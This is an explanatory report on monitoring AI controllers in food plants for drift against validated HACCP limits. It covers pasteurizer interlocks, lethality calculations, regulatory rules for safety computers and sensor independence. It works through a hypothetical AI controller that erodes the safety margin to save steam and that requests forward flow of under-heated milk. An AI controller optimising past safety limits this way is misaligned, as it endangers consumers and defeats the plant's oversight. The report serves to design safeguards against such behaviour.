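# Monitoring AI Controllers in Food Processing for Drift Against Validated Process Limits

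## How food processes are validated and where an AI controller fits

Milk, canned soup, cooked ham and many other foods are made safe by a treatment in the factory, most often heating at a stated temperature for a stated time. Scientists first gather evidence that a combination of settings controls the hazard. That combination is called a validated process, and the plant keeps to it. Automatic controllers hold the process at these settings by comparing each measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and adjusting a valve or pump to bring the two together. People traditionally choose the setpoints. An AI controller is software that takes over some of that choice, using a learned model or policy to pick process settings, usually to save energy or raise output. Because it picks settings repeatedly, the values that actually reach the food can move gradually relative to the validated limits,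 which is called parameter drift.

An imaginary dairy runs its pasteurizer at 74 °C. The pasteurizer heats a continuous stream of milk for a short time, and US rules for this type require the milk to stay at or above 161 °F (71.7 °C) for 15 seconds. An AI controller assigned to save steam lowers the setpoint by 0.1 °C each week. The dairy spends less on steam, and nobody gets sick. After 23 weeks the setpoint is 71.7 °C, and in week 24 it drops below the legal minimum. The dairy needs to know who would notice this drift, and in which week.

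The pasteurizer operator is the obvious person to notice the drift. *Hazard Analysis Critical Control Points (HACCP)*, a University of Florida guide by Newslow and Schmidt, gives a sample plan in which the operator checks and signs the temperature chart every two hours. If the line ran round the clock, the operators would sign about 1,900 times in those 23 weeks, and each signature would be correct because the milk was hot enough each time. A technician who tested the thermometer would find it accurate, and the energy manager would welcome the lower steam bill. The flow diversion device, a valve that sends under-heated milk back for reheating, would begin to act only when the readings reached the limit. No one in this dairy has the job of comparing several months of charts, which would reveal the downward trend.

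### Hazard analysis and critical control points

Most food plants manage safety with a system called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. The international reference for it is *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969, last revised in 2022) from Codex Alimentarius, the joint food standards body of two United Nations agencies. A plant that follows the seven HACCP principles analyses the hazards in its product and then identifies the critical control points, the steps at which control is essential. For each point, it sets a validated critical limit, a way of monitoring, and a corrective action for when the limit is not met. It also validates the whole plan, verifies that the plan works in practice, and keeps records of all this.

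The system relies on controlling a few process steps because tests on the finished food come too late. The US National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF), in its *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), considered microbiological testing seldom effective for monitoring because results take too long. Operators therefore monitor temperatures, times and flows as proxies for bacteria, which can't be counted quickly enough. This works only as long as the relationship between the readings and the bacteria holds, and three separate activities help maintain it.

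Validation means obtaining evidence that a control measure, if properly applied, can control the hazard to the required degree. Monitoring is a planned sequence of measurements to check whether the plant is applying the measure now. Verification uses further checks, such as calibrating instruments, reviewing records, sampling the product and auditing, to determine whether the measure works, or has worked, as intended. Under the Codex Alimentarius, someone other than the person who does the monitoring should carry out these checks.

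Codex Alimentarius' *Guidelines for the Validation of Food Safety Control Measures* (2008) use the example of an uncooked fermented sausage to distinguish validation, monitoring and verification, which are easy to confuse. An authority requires a certain reduction in disease-causing *E. coli*. The maker validates the process by showing that a given fall in pH during fermentation and a given loss of available water during ripening achieve that reduction, provided that the raw meat starts below a certain level of contamination. The maker then monitors the process by measuring the pH and weight of the sausages, and verifies it by periodically testing for *E. coli* itself and reviewing the monitoring records.

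American usage differed for a time, with NACMCF defining validation as one element of verification. An article in Food Safety Magazine treats the 2008 guidelines as a landmark because they separated the two. The separation is useful for a process that adjusts itself, because a plant can monitor a limit without a lapse even when the evidence supporting that limit no longer applies. FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Risk-Based Preventive Controls for Human Food* quotes the US regulations as defining monitoring as assessing whether control measures are "operating as intended". It is unclear whose intention this refers to when software chose the setpoint.

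According to the Institute of Food Technologists column *Top Tips for Better Process Validation*, low-acid canned foods were the first products for which US regulators really demanded validation. The target organism is *Clostridium botulinum*, whose heat-resistant spores can grow in a sealed can and produce a lethal toxin. A process authority, a qualified expert in thermal processing, develops the process, and the canner files it with the US Food and Drug Administration. For a product without a history, the expert may need to measure how fast spores die at several temperatures and how fast heat penetrates the can, and to test whether a harmless stand-in organism survives in cans deliberately contaminated with it. The canner then chooses a validated process, called the scheduled process, and must follow it.

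These tests take place under deliberately unfavourable conditions. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Commercial sterilization of low-acid food in hermetically sealed containers* calls for testing under the most adverse conditions that could occur in normal production, and for finding the slowest-heating spot in the retort, the pressure vessel that cooks the sealed cans. Under the Codex Alimentarius guidelines, a process moved from the pilot plant to full scale may need extra margin because it varies more there. The guidelines also describe another route, in which the plant collects data during full production for, for example, three to six weeks. Either route provides evidence about particular settings, products and equipment. An AI controller that changes the settings every hour could move them outside the range covered by this evidence unless a separate control prevents it.

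### Critical limits and operating limits

A critical limit separates acceptable food from unacceptable food. Under the Codex Alimentarius, a breach indicates that the plant has probably produced unsafe food, so the plant sets aside the affected product, assesses it, brings the process back under control and records the cause.

Sensible plants do not run at that value. Newslow and Schmidt recommend a stricter operating limit, which leaves room to correct the process before it breaches the critical limit. Suppose the imaginary dairy sets its operating limit at 73 °C. The falling setpoint passes this limit in week 11, thirteen weeks before it passes the critical limit, which leaves ample time to investigate the controller. Codex Alimentarius similarly says that, where possible, plants should adjust the process when monitoring shows a trend towards a deviation, before the deviation occurs.

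Newslow and Schmidt advise plants to leave operating limits off the HACCP plan form and to discuss them, if at all, in an accompanying narrative. This is reasonable advice for a plant that people run, since it keeps the form short and reserves the alarm for real danger. But the form that the operator signs then lists only one temperature, 161 °F (71.7 °C), and a reading of 72.5 °C satisfies it. The engineers had a reason for choosing 74 °C, which the AI controller takes into account only if one of them builds it in.

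The safety margin is the gap between the setpoint and the critical limit. Food Safety Magazine explains that worst-case studies set the minimum process and the plant then operates above it, so the schedule is somewhat excessive on purpose. If a controller's objective counts only steam use, the whole excess counts as waste. On most days the excess is in fact unnecessary, because the worst case is rare. Drift toward the limit is therefore hard to argue against, since it brings savings every week and the margin is needed on perhaps one day in a thousand.

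A pasteurizer's limit also includes time. The milk must stay hot for 15 seconds, and that time depends on how fast the pump moves it through the holding tube. Newslow and Schmidt accept a plan that lists only temperature if the regulator has set and sealed the pump, since the time then cannot vary. If a flow meter controls the speed, they want the plant to monitor time as a critical limit too. A temperature-only plan is therefore no longer adequate once an AI controller can change the pump speed. A 5% increase in flow would cut the holding time from 15 seconds to 14.3 without changing the temperature chart.

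### The arithmetic of heat treatment

How much safety does half a degree buy? Food scientists answer with three quantities. The D-value is the time at a constant temperature that kills 90% of a given organism. If N₀ organisms are present at the start, the number left after time t is

N = N₀ · 10^(−t/D)

Two D-values of heating leave 1% alive, three leave 0.1%, and so on. The D-value itself falls as the temperature rises, and the z-value expresses how steeply: it is the rise in temperature that makes D ten times shorter. With a reference temperature T_ref,

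D(T) = D_ref · 10^((T_ref − T)/z)

Real processes do not hold one temperature exactly, so the calculation goes step by step. A short interval Δt at temperature T contributes Δt/D(T) tenfold reductions. Substituting the expression for D(T) and adding up the intervals gives a total of F/D_ref reductions, where F is the sum of all the intervals after each has received a weight for its temperature. For canned food the convention is a reference of 121.1 °C (250 °F) and a z-value of 10 °C, and the sum then has the name F0, or lethality:

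F0 = Σ 10^((T − 121.1)/10) · Δt

The unit is minutes. An F0 of 3 means that the treatment kills as much as three minutes at 121.1 °C would.

The table applies the formula to three minutes at each of three constant temperatures. Its fourth column assumes a D-value of 0.25 minutes at 121.1 °C, rounded to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Temperature, held for 3 minutes | Weight per minute | F0 (minutes) | Tenfold reductions | Time needed for F0 = 3.0 |
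|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121.1 °C | 1.000 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 3 min 0 s |
| 120.6 °C | 0.891 | 2.67 | 10.7 | 3 min 22 s |
| 120.1 °C | 0.794 | 2.38 | 9.5 | 3 min 47 s |

Running half a degree below 121.1 °C reduces lethality by 11%, and running a full degree below reduces it by 21%. The effect on survivors is much larger because their number depends exponentially on lethality. Under the same assumption, about 20 times as many spores survive at 120.6 °C as at 121.1 °C, and nearly 300 times as many at 120.1 °C. The absolute numbers remain tiny in all three cases, so a plant could run a degree low for a long time before anything visible went wrong.

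The same reasoning applies to milk, with a lower reference temperature and a z-value that suits the bacteria in question. If z is 7 °C, the imaginary dairy's slide from 74 °C to 71.7 °C cuts the killing effect of each second in the holding tube to 47% of what it was, even though every chart looks normal throughout.

The worked example assumes that the food jumps to the stated temperature and stays there for exactly three minutes. In practice, a retort takes time to reach its temperature. It took seven minutes in the pilot-plant trials in *Simple, Practical, and Efficient On-line Correction of Process Deviations in Batch Retort* (Simpson, Figueroa and Teixeira, 2008). The centre of the can lags behind the retort, especially in solid foods, through which heat travels only by conduction. Ignoring the heating-up period errs on the safe side, because it leaves out some killing that took place.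 Using the retort's temperature in the formula instead of the can's is dangerous, because it counts heat that has not yet reached the coldest part of the food. Simpson and colleagues therefore calculate lethality from the temperature at the cold spot inside the can.

Anyone using the last column of the table to optimise a process may be tempted to trade temperature for time, because a cooler process can be just as lethal if it runs longer. Canners already make this trade to rescue a batch after the steam supply falters. Suppose the scheduled process takes 60 minutes, the equivalent process at the lower temperature takes 80, and the temperature drop lasts 6 minutes. The usual industrial correction extends the whole process to 80 minutes, as though the retort had been cool throughout. Simpson and colleagues proposed extending it only in proportion to the length of the drop, which here gives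 60 + (80 − 60) × 6/60, or 62 minutes.

Equal lethality does not by itself make a changed process legally acceptable, however. As Simpson and colleagues describe the US rules, a batch that misses its scheduled process needs full reprocessing, destruction, or evaluation by a process authority, and the canner must document how the batch was judged safe. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency tells plants never to alter a scheduled process except at the direction of a processing expert. An AI controller that traded a degree for 47 seconds could calculate the lethality correctly and still depart from the process the plant must follow.

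### Control layers and the places an AI can act

A processing line has several layers of control. At the bottom are the sensors and valves. Above them is a local controller, usually a small industrial computer running simple, fixed logic, which reads a sensor and moves a valve many times a minute to hold the setpoint. The next layer is supervisory software, which shows operators the state of the line, stores the data and may include an optimiser that works out better setpoints. A separate safety interlock blocks or diverts the process when a condition is not met, whatever the main controller commands. In a US milk pasteurizer, a dedicated, sealed computer operates this interlock.

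CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes where AI enters such a stack. Nine government agencies from seven countries produced the guidance, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies. Most of its examples are advisory models that spot early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators. It also mentions small pre-trained models inside local controllers, for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping a machine in a known safe state. The guidance covers critical infrastructure in general and contains no food-plant data, so it offers informed advice about these systems but no evidence of how often they drift.

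An AI can act on a food process in three ways. It can advise an operator, who decides whether to change the setpoint. It can write the setpoint itself and leave the local controller to hold it. Or it can replace the local controller and move the valves directly.

Limiting the AI to advice appears safest because a person must approve each change, but this guards against sudden bad suggestions much better than against slow ones, unless the screen also shows the distance from the original setting. CISA suggests that plants pass such recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. The imaginary dairy could still have reached the same temperature this way. If the software proposed a reduction of 0.1 °C every Monday, the operator could find each one harmless and agree, and nobody would ever have approved the total reduction of 2.3 °C.

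When the AI writes setpoints, the local controller still works well, so the chart shows a temperature that stays close to its setpoint. This is misleading for an operator who has learned to judge a line by how steadily it holds the setpoint, because control looks excellent even while the setpoint itself is moving.

A learned policy that turns sensor readings directly into valve positions may have no setpoints. Without setpoints, there is no record of them to inspect, and drift shows only in the measured temperatures and flows. Timing also matters more with direct control, and CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the strict timing demands of industrial control. It urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies would limit such use where no human is in the loop.

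Software that changes a setpoint during a process predates the current wave of AI. In a second scheme, Simpson and colleagues had a computer track the retort's temperature, calculate the temperature at the can's cold spot from a heat-transfer model, and add up the lethality as it accrued. After a drop in temperature, the program found the lowest new retort temperature that would still reach the target lethality on schedule and set the retort to it. If that temperature exceeded the vessel's limit, the program lengthened the process instead. They tested the method on cans of ravioli, cutting off the steam by hand, and then ran a wide computer search that found no conditions under which the corrected process would fall short of the target lethality.

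Their program used equations from physics, not learned from data, and it only corrected upwards after a fault. But if the same search were run during normal operation to minimize steam cost, it would find the coolest process that just meets the lethality target, leaving almost no safety margin. Whether the margin survives therefore depends largely on whether the designers set the software's constraint at the minimum lethality or at the minimum plus the margin.

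At any of the three points of action, the model may be frozen or may keep learning. Engineers train and test a frozen model before installing it, and its internal parameters then stay fixed. Its setpoints can still change with inputs such as milk temperature, throughput and energy price, but the rule that turns inputs into setpoints remains the one the engineers tested. A model that keeps learning revises that rule using plant data, so the rule in use today is not the one engineers tested last month. Regular retraining falls between the two, because each model stays frozen until a new one replaces it.

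Continued learning is also the simplest explanation for the dairy's gradual drift. The steam meter registers the savings from each small reduction within the hour, but the controller gets no immediate signal if bacteria survive. At best, a laboratory result arrives days later, and at these levels of contamination it will almost always be clean. A system that learns from such feedback will keep making reductions to cut costs unless its designers have supplied the limit separately. CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person must intervene wherever AI actively updates control logic. It also advises operators to keep refining their models with new data, but in a food plant every refinement may require a review of whether the old evidence still covers the process.

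### Four kinds of drift

In this setting, "drift" can mean four different things, and checking readings against the critical limit reliably detects only one of them.

That one is movement of the setpoint, the parameter drift in the imaginary dairy. The thermometer and the limit are both right, but the milk is getting cooler. The check detects this only when the temperature crosses the limit. To detect it earlier, somebody has to compare readings with the operating limit or with readings from previous months.

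Sensor drift is a gradual change in a measuring instrument's error. If a retort's thermometer drifts until it reads 0.5 °C too high, the controller closes the steam valve slightly to bring the reading back to target. The chart stays flat at 121.1 °C while the retort runs at 120.6 °C, and a three-minute exposure loses 11% of its lethality. Detecting this takes a second instrument, because the thermometer's own record contains the error. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency advises plants to compare the recording thermometer with an independent one at least once during each process. It allows the recorder to read up to 0.5 °C lower than the other thermometer, which leads the plant to overcook, but never higher, which would hide undercooking.

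A falling setpoint makes sensor error more dangerous, because the margin above the legal minimum is there partly to absorb that error. At 74 °C, the dairy could tolerate a thermometer that read 0.6 °C high. By week 18 the setpoint had fallen to 72.2 °C, and with the same thermometer the milk would have been at 71.6 °C, below the legal minimum, six weeks before any chart showed a problem.

Model drift is the loss of accuracy in a learned model because the plant, the product or the data have changed since training. CISA lists it among the main risks of AI in industrial control and names altered production processes as one cause. A new steam valve that opens faster than the old one would be enough to cause drift. If the model then lets the measured temperature fall below the limit, the ordinary check detects the low temperature but not the drift that caused it. If the model estimates something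 that nobody measures during production, such as the temperature at the centre of a can, the check cannot detect the error. The estimate can then be wrong for months, and only an occasional direct measurement, with a probe inside a test can, would reveal it.

In the fourth case, the limit no longer fits the product, even though the settings, sensors and model may all be in order. If a cook makes a sauce thicker, heat reaches the middle of the can more slowly. A filling machine may start to put slightly more in each can. Deposits can narrow a holding tube, so that milk passes through in less time at the same flow rate. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency lists viscosity, fill weight and the empty space at the top of the can among the factors a plant may have to control for the scheduled process to hold. It also calls for tests of heat distribution in the retort to be repeated after relevant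 changes, and every two or three years to allow for wear. But Newslow and Schmidt note that plants often manage such secondary factors in programmes separate from the temperature chart. Comparing readings with the limit can't reveal the problem, because the limit itself is wrong. The plant has to revalidate the process, which means showing again, after a change, that it still controls the hazard. The Codex Alimentarius guidelines include changes of recipe, time and temperature among the reasons to do so. An AI controller that also governs earlier steps can itself make revalidation necessary. If it thickens a sauce slightly to fill cans faster, the centre of each can heats more slowly than it did in the tests, even though the retort's temperature and time are unchanged.

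## What the rules require of independent sensors and automatic cut-offs

The imaginary dairy's falling setpoint would eventually trigger a piece of hardware, the flow diversion device. Regulators specify in detail how this valve must work and which computer may operate it, and they require tests every three months. A milk pasteurizer is therefore a working example of how to keep other controllers, including a learning one, away from a safety device.

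In a typical pasteurizer, a pump draws cold raw milk from a supply tank through the regenerator, where outgoing hot milk warms it. The milk then passes through a heater, a holding tube and a flow diversion device. The temperature sensor that controls the device must sit no more than 46 cm upstream of its inlet, according to the text that South Dakota DANR (2025), the state's agriculture department, published with proposed amendments. When the milk at that sensor cools to the cut-out temperature, the device sends it back to the supply tank. When the milk warms past the cut-in temperature, it can flow forward again. In the regenerator, only thin metal separates raw from pasteurized milk, so the pasteurized side must stay at least 6.9 kPa (1 psi) above the raw side. Any leak then pushes pasteurized milk into the raw milk.

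These rules come from FDA's *Grade "A" Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* (2023), a model regulation that US states adopt and enforce. The edition in force varies by state. Washington moved from the 2017 revision to the 2023 one only in late 2025, according to the Washington State Register's *Standards for the production of milk and milk products* (2025). Oregon proposed adopting the newer 2025 revision in August 2026, and its Department of Agriculture expected no substantial new burden on dairies (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). The 2023 text is probably still a good guide to the rules for safety computers, because the list of accepted amendments in the Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *2025 PMO Changes* mentions no change to them, although it describes many entries only as clarifications.

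### Why computers need stricter rules than wiring

Section VI of the ordinance's Appendix H covers computers that operate a pasteurizer's safety devices. FDA thinks such a computer should essentially just replace the earlier relays and switches, but lists three ways in which it differs from them.

A wired circuit responds to the thermometer continuously, whereas a computer carries out its instructions one at a time. In FDA's example, a computer is in contact with the flow diversion device for one millisecond and busy with other steps for the next hundred. During those hundred milliseconds, the valve stays where it is, whatever the temperature. This is normally harmless because the cycle repeats many times a second. It becomes dangerous if another computer interrupts the cycle or a rarely used jump instruction sends the program elsewhere, because milk can then keep flowing forward with nothing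 checking its temperature.

A few keystrokes can also completely alter a computer program without changing how the cabinet looks. FDA's remedy is to seal access to the program and have a procedure for the regulator to confirm that the computer holds the correct one before resealing it.

The third difference concerns programming errors. FDA holds that a safety program must be free of errors, and that it can be because the task is small enough for a short program. It therefore wants the program to be simple and limited in scope. This reasoning does not extend to a learned policy, whose behaviour may depend on thousands or millions of fitted numbers. An inspector can't read through those the way they could read the logic of a short program.

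### A separate computer for each pasteurizer

Each pasteurizer must have its own public health computer, which does no routine plant work except closely related jobs such as cycling valves during cleaning. No other computer may command it, override its outputs or put it on standby. FDA does not allow it to have an address to which another computer could send instructions.

Other systems have two limited connections to the safety controller. They can receive its status through a separate one-way wire. They can also request an operation, such as starting a pump, by switching on one of its inputs, and its program allows or blocks the operation depending on the pasteurizer's state. Relays, diodes or optical couplers at these connections prevent other systems from driving the safety outputs directly.

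The public health computer must read all its inputs and update all its outputs at least once a second, in a fixed order, and FDA prohibits instructions that could change that order. The flow diversion device may then take up to one more second to reach its fully diverted position. A total delay of two seconds makes no difference for the dairy's drift of 0.1 °C a week, but it matters more if a controller acts abruptly. If an AI controller shut the steam valve and the milk at the sensor cooled by 0.5 °C a second, the last milk to go forward could be almost 1 °C below the cut-out temperature, and any lag in the sensor would add to that.

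When power is lost, every safety control must go to its fail-safe position, which for the valve means diverting the milk. The controls must also be in that position while the computer is on standby or running its start-up checks. Some industrial computers have a switch that restores each output to its last state after a power failure. In a pasteurizer, this could restart forward flow before the computer had read the temperature, so the switch must be set to "off" or "fail-safe".

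The program is stored in read-only memory, and the vendor gives the regulator a way to verify it, typically a copy. The regulator checks the program at start-up, during normal operation and whenever somebody has broken the seal. Engineers testing industrial machines often force an output on or off regardless of the program. If the public health computer has this function, indicator lights must show its status, and every forced output must be cleared before the regulator applies the seal.

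The 2023 revision also covers safety devices that communicate over a data network. The network must be dedicated to a single pasteurizer, and the regulator seals its switching equipment and ports. A device whose legal limits can be changed electronically needs a sealed hardware switch that disables this function. A modern motor drive on a milk pump might need one, because software could otherwise raise the pump's maximum speed and shorten the holding time without changing anything in the public health computer.

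### What happens when an AI controller requests forward flow

Suppose the dairy's AI controller is behind on its production target and the milk at the sensor is at 71.0 °C, 0.7 °C below the legal minimum. The valve is already diverting the milk. The AI controller switches on its forward-flow request, and within a second the public health computer reads this signal along with its other inputs.

FDA uses flow charts to set out the decision that follows. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Criteria for the evaluation of computerized food safety controls* also describe the Canadian version in words. During production, the milk must be above the pasteurization temperature and the manual divert control must be off. If the pasteurizer uses a flow meter to control holding time, the flow must also be below the high-flow alarm and above 5% of the maximum, since a lower reading suggests a lost signal.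 A delay equal to the legal holding time must also have passed. At 71.0 °C the temperature condition fails, so the milk continues to return to the supply tank even if the AI controller repeats its request.

The AI controller can get forward flow only by heating the milk more. In a common type of diversion device, the first of two valves moves to the forward position after the milk passes the cut-in temperature. If the space between the valves does not drain by itself, milk normally flushes it for one to five seconds before the second valve moves. The device would block under-heated milk in the same way whether the controller's request for forward flow resulted from a faulty sensor, a programming error or an intruder in the plant's network.

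The table shows the response to some other actions by the controller.

| Action by the AI controller | Response of the safety devices |
|---|---|
| Lowers the heating setpoint from 74 °C to 72 °C | None, because the milk is still above the cut-out temperature |
| Raises the flow above the high-flow alarm | Milk diverts, and goes forward only after the flow has been legal again for at least 15 seconds (25 for some combinations of product and temperature) |
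| Requests the booster pump while milk is diverting | The pump stays off |
| Triggers the cleaning mode during production | Milk diverts for at least ten minutes before the cleaning cycle can move the valve |

The top row describes the drift in the imaginary dairy. FDA provides logic diagrams for the two valves of the diversion device, the recorder that triggers diversion, the timing pump and the booster pump, but not for the steam valve. The rules therefore let an AI controller choose any heating setpoint, and they do not prevent any part of the drift from 74 °C to 71.7 °C. The interlock may even cause the setpoint to move towards the limit. Diverted milk brings in no revenue and hotter milk requires more steam, so a controller that learns from both will tend to settle just above the cut-out temperature. A safety filter, the interlock's theoretical counterpart, can have the same effect if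 its designers place the constraint at the legal minimum.

Dairies can sometimes replace a cut-off with a physical margin. A proposal published by South Dakota DANR removes the high-flow alarm for pasteurizers that divert at 194 °F (90 °C) or above and have a holding tube at least ten times as long as necessary. Its example is a system running at 212 °F (100 °C) and 100 gallons per minute, which needs a 1.2-inch tube. With a 12-inch tube, the flow would have to exceed 1,000 gallons per minute before the milk spent too little time in it, which would take about 100 times the system's design pressure drop. The Idaho State Department of Agriculture lists the proposal as accepted. In such a plant, an AI controller with full control of the pump could not shorten the holding time below the required minimum.

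### How Canada's criteria compare

Canada requires nearly the same design for its milk pasteurizers. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency also requires each pasteurizer to have a dedicated computer that no other computer controls, with a one-second cycle, fail-safe positions and a sealed program. Much of the wording matches FDA's, including the definition of a computer as "a very large number of on-off switches". The two texts evidently share an origin, so their agreement is weak evidence that the design is right.

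Unlike the US rules, Canada's criteria have no provision for other computers to request operations from the safety computer. An AI controller could receive status signals, but the criteria do not describe a way for it to request forward flow. The criteria also cover corrupted memory in more detail than the US rules do. Voltage spikes can alter a program while it runs, and one suggested remedy is to keep one copy in working memory and another in read-only memory, and have the computer compare them routinely. If they differ, the computer goes into default mode, which diverts the milk.

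Canada's suggested test for interference from other systems has two stages. The tester sets the selector to cleaning, waits ten minutes, forces each output on by hand and confirms that the corresponding pump or valve operates. The tester then sets the selector to production and forces the same outputs again, and the booster pump and the diversion device must not respond. Without the first stage, a pump that stayed still during production might just have a loose wire. An engineer could test an AI controller's connections in the same way, by deliberately sending forbidden requests.

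### Requirements for the thermometers

A pasteurizer has two thermometers that matter for safety: the indicating thermometer, which a person reads, and the recorder-controller, which draws the temperature chart and triggers the diversion. The table combines FDA's specifications with the test criteria in the Alabama Administrative Code's *Pasteurization Equipment and Controls*, the state's version of the tests in the ordinance.

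| | Indicating thermometer | Recorder-controller |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ±0.25 °C | ±0.5 °C |
| Maximum drift in three months, if digital | 0.2 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Reference for comparison | Inspector's test thermometer | Indicating thermometer |
| How often | Every three months | Every three months, and daily |

The metric figures are rounded. The rules give both 0.25 °C and 0.2 °C as equivalents of 0.5 °F, which is 0.28 °C.

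The inspector checks the indicating thermometer by placing it and a test thermometer in a stirred bath near the cut-out temperature and comparing their readings twice. The test thermometer must be accurate to about 0.1 °C, with a calibration traceable to the US national standards institute. If the pasteurizer fails, it may not run until someone has corrected the cause and the regulator has verified the repair. The recorder-controller must never read higher than the indicating thermometer. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency recommends the same rule for retorts.

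Digital thermometers must also monitor their own circuits. FDA says they should detect open circuits, short circuits, poor connections and faulty components, and the display must go blank or become unreadable when they do. The regulator must be able to seal both the probe and the display case, and the calibration needs protection against unauthorised changes. Self-diagnosis works well for a broken sensor but does little about one that has no electrical fault and reads 0.6 °C too high. The inaccurate sensor is more dangerous because its readings look normal.

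The tolerances can add up. Suppose the inspector's thermometer reads 0.1 °C high and the indicating thermometer reads 0.25 °C above that, which is within its limit. The recorder-controller agrees exactly with the indicating thermometer, as the rules allow. Over the next three months, both plant thermometers drift upwards by another 0.2 °C. Milk that appears to be at 71.7 °C is then at 71.15 °C. With the z-value of 7 °C used earlier for the dairy, the kill rate in the holding tube is 10^(−0.55/7), or 83%, of the intended rate. All these errors are unlikely to point the same way at once, but a dairy whose AI controller had used up the margin would depend on that not happening.

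### What makes two sensors independent

Two sensors are independent if no single fault can make both wrong in the same way at the same time. Besides a second probe on the pipe, this requires separate wiring and electronics, locations that do not expose both sensors to the same local disturbance, and calibrations that do not depend on the same reference.

FDA requires a recorder-controller's cut-off to use the same sensor as its recording pen, so the two are not independent. Sharing a sensor ensures that the chart shows the temperature on which the cut-off acted, but if the sensor reads too high, both the cut-off and the chart will be wrong. An operator can detect the error only by comparing the chart with the indicating thermometer. Operators do this daily and after each change of chart. A circular chart lasts at most twelve hours, so in a plant that uses them the fault could go unnoticed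 for half a day.

An AI controller also needs a temperature reading, and the cheapest arrangement is to use the signal from the public health computer, which may pass on the status of its inputs. Suppose the controller holds a setpoint of 72.0 °C, the cut-out temperature is 71.7 °C, and a fault makes a sensor read 0.6 °C too high. The outcome depends on which devices use the faulty reading.

| Source of the 0.6 °C error | Actual milk temperature | Cut-off's reading | Result |
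|---|---|---|---|
| AI controller's own sensor | 71.4 °C | 71.4 °C | Milk diverts |
| Cut-off's own sensor | 72.0 °C | 72.6 °C | Milk is hot enough, but the cut-off would act 0.6 °C too late |
| One sensor that both use | 71.4 °C | 72.0 °C | No diversion until an operator compares the thermometers |
| Calibration of every thermometer in the plant | 71.4 °C | 72.0 °C | No diversion, and the thermometers agree |

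If the AI controller and the cut-off share a sensor, one reading that is too high is enough to send underheated milk forward, because the controller lowers the milk's temperature in response and the cut-off relies on the same false reading. With separate sensors, this happens only if both fail. A plant that installs an AI controller should therefore give it its own sensor, even though the pipe already has an accurate one.

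The bottom row is the hardest case to rule out, since every plant calibrates its instruments against something. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, the indicating thermometer is set against the test thermometer, and the recorder-controller is set against the indicating thermometer, so an error in the test thermometer passes to both. The safeguard is annual calibration of a digital test thermometer by an official laboratory, the manufacturer or a trained regulator. Between calibrations, a second test thermometer with a different calibration history would reveal a discrepancy.

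Shared electronics can also make both sensors unreliable. Radio signals from a hand-held transmitter can disturb electronic instruments, and the test form that South Dakota DANR reproduces includes a check for this interference every three months. A fault in a shared input card would affect both probes. Probes placed side by side can both become coated with milk deposits, but if they are far apart, their readings may differ because the milk has cooled between them. An alarm that compares the two readings needs a tolerance for ordinary differences, so it will miss any error smaller than that tolerance.

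Engineers worry about common causes because, once two sensors are fairly reliable, nearly all the remaining danger comes from what they share, and buying a better probe reduces it very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that each sensor reads dangerously high for one-thousandth of the time. If their faults are unrelated, both read high together for one-millionth of the time. But if 5% of each sensor's faulty time comes from a cause that affects both, they read high together for about one twenty-thousandth of the time, which is fifty times as often.

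### What the interlock does not protect

The interlock acts on a few measurements, most importantly the temperature at the end of the holding tube. It does not measure how long each portion of milk spends in the tube. Testers confirm the holding time every six months, and between tests the plant relies on a sealed pump or a flow meter. Deposits that narrow the tube therefore do not trigger a diversion, even though they shorten the holding time.

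The criteria in both countries apply only to milk pasteurizers, so a plant that puts an AI controller on an oven, dryer, extruder or fryer can't count on the equipment having a sealed and regularly tested cut-off of this kind. A cut-off is also harder to build for these machines. A pasteurizer can send milk back through a pipe, but an oven line needs somewhere to divert half-baked pies. Their safety also depends on the temperature inside each pie, which no permanently installed probe can measure.

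Canning relies more on people. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency recommends an indicating thermometer, a recorder, a pressure gauge and a temperature controller for each retort, but its equipment list includes no automatic device that holds back an underprocessed load. A competent person runs or supervises the retort, starts timing only after it has vented and reached the process temperature, and reads the indicating thermometer at the start and at least once more during the process. If the clock does not show seconds, the operator adds a minute to both the venting time and the process time. The agency also advises restricting access to critical settings. This is sensible but not the same as FDA's separation of computers, because an AI controller that writes setpoints needs that access.

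The milk rules still mention tapes, telephone modems and memory chips that ultraviolet light erases, but they have no provision for a learned model. They would still keep one out of the public health computer. A model that goes on learning could not sit in read-only memory, and a frozen model would fail a different requirement, because FDA allows only minor departures from its logic diagrams. Outside that computer, the rules barely address how an AI controller should choose a setpoint, how far it may move or who should review it. The Wisconsin DATCP's current guidance, *Electronic Record Requirements* (2026), refers plants with questions about pasteurizer controls to a specialist on the state's staff, and a dairy with an AI controller would probably need to consult that specialist.

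The design also depends on the people who test and seal it. Regulators normally do this, but a plant in the voluntary HACCP programme may use its own qualified staff if the regulator accepts them. Other plants may do so temporarily in an emergency. Staff who do this temporary testing must have carried out all the tests in front of a regulator within the past year. In 2025 Minnesota's agriculture department proposed extending that period to two years, because the sessions take regulators and staff a lot of time. The proposal is in the collection from South Dakota DANR but not on Idaho's list of accepted changes.

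Compliance with the rules does not show how often these devices fail. A passed test shows only that the valve moved within a second on that day. If a hidden fault is equally likely to arise at any time between three-monthly tests, it will last about six and a half weeks on average before the next test. Daily checks find some faults much sooner, including a recorder that reads too high, but a sluggish valve may go unnoticed until the inspector tests it. FDA's criteria contain no failure rates for valves, sensors or safety programs, so a dairy can't use them to work out how much of its safety margin an interlock could replace. Working that out would require records of how often pasteurizers in use diverted, or failed to divert, when they should have.

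## What control theory can guarantee about hard constraints

The pasteurizer's interlock blocks under-heated milk but leaves the choice of heating setpoint to the controller. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by adjusting its inputs, has several methods for keeping that setpoint within limits. Some are proven to work, but each proof assumes conditions that a food plant may not meet.

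### Why an optimiser settles at a limit

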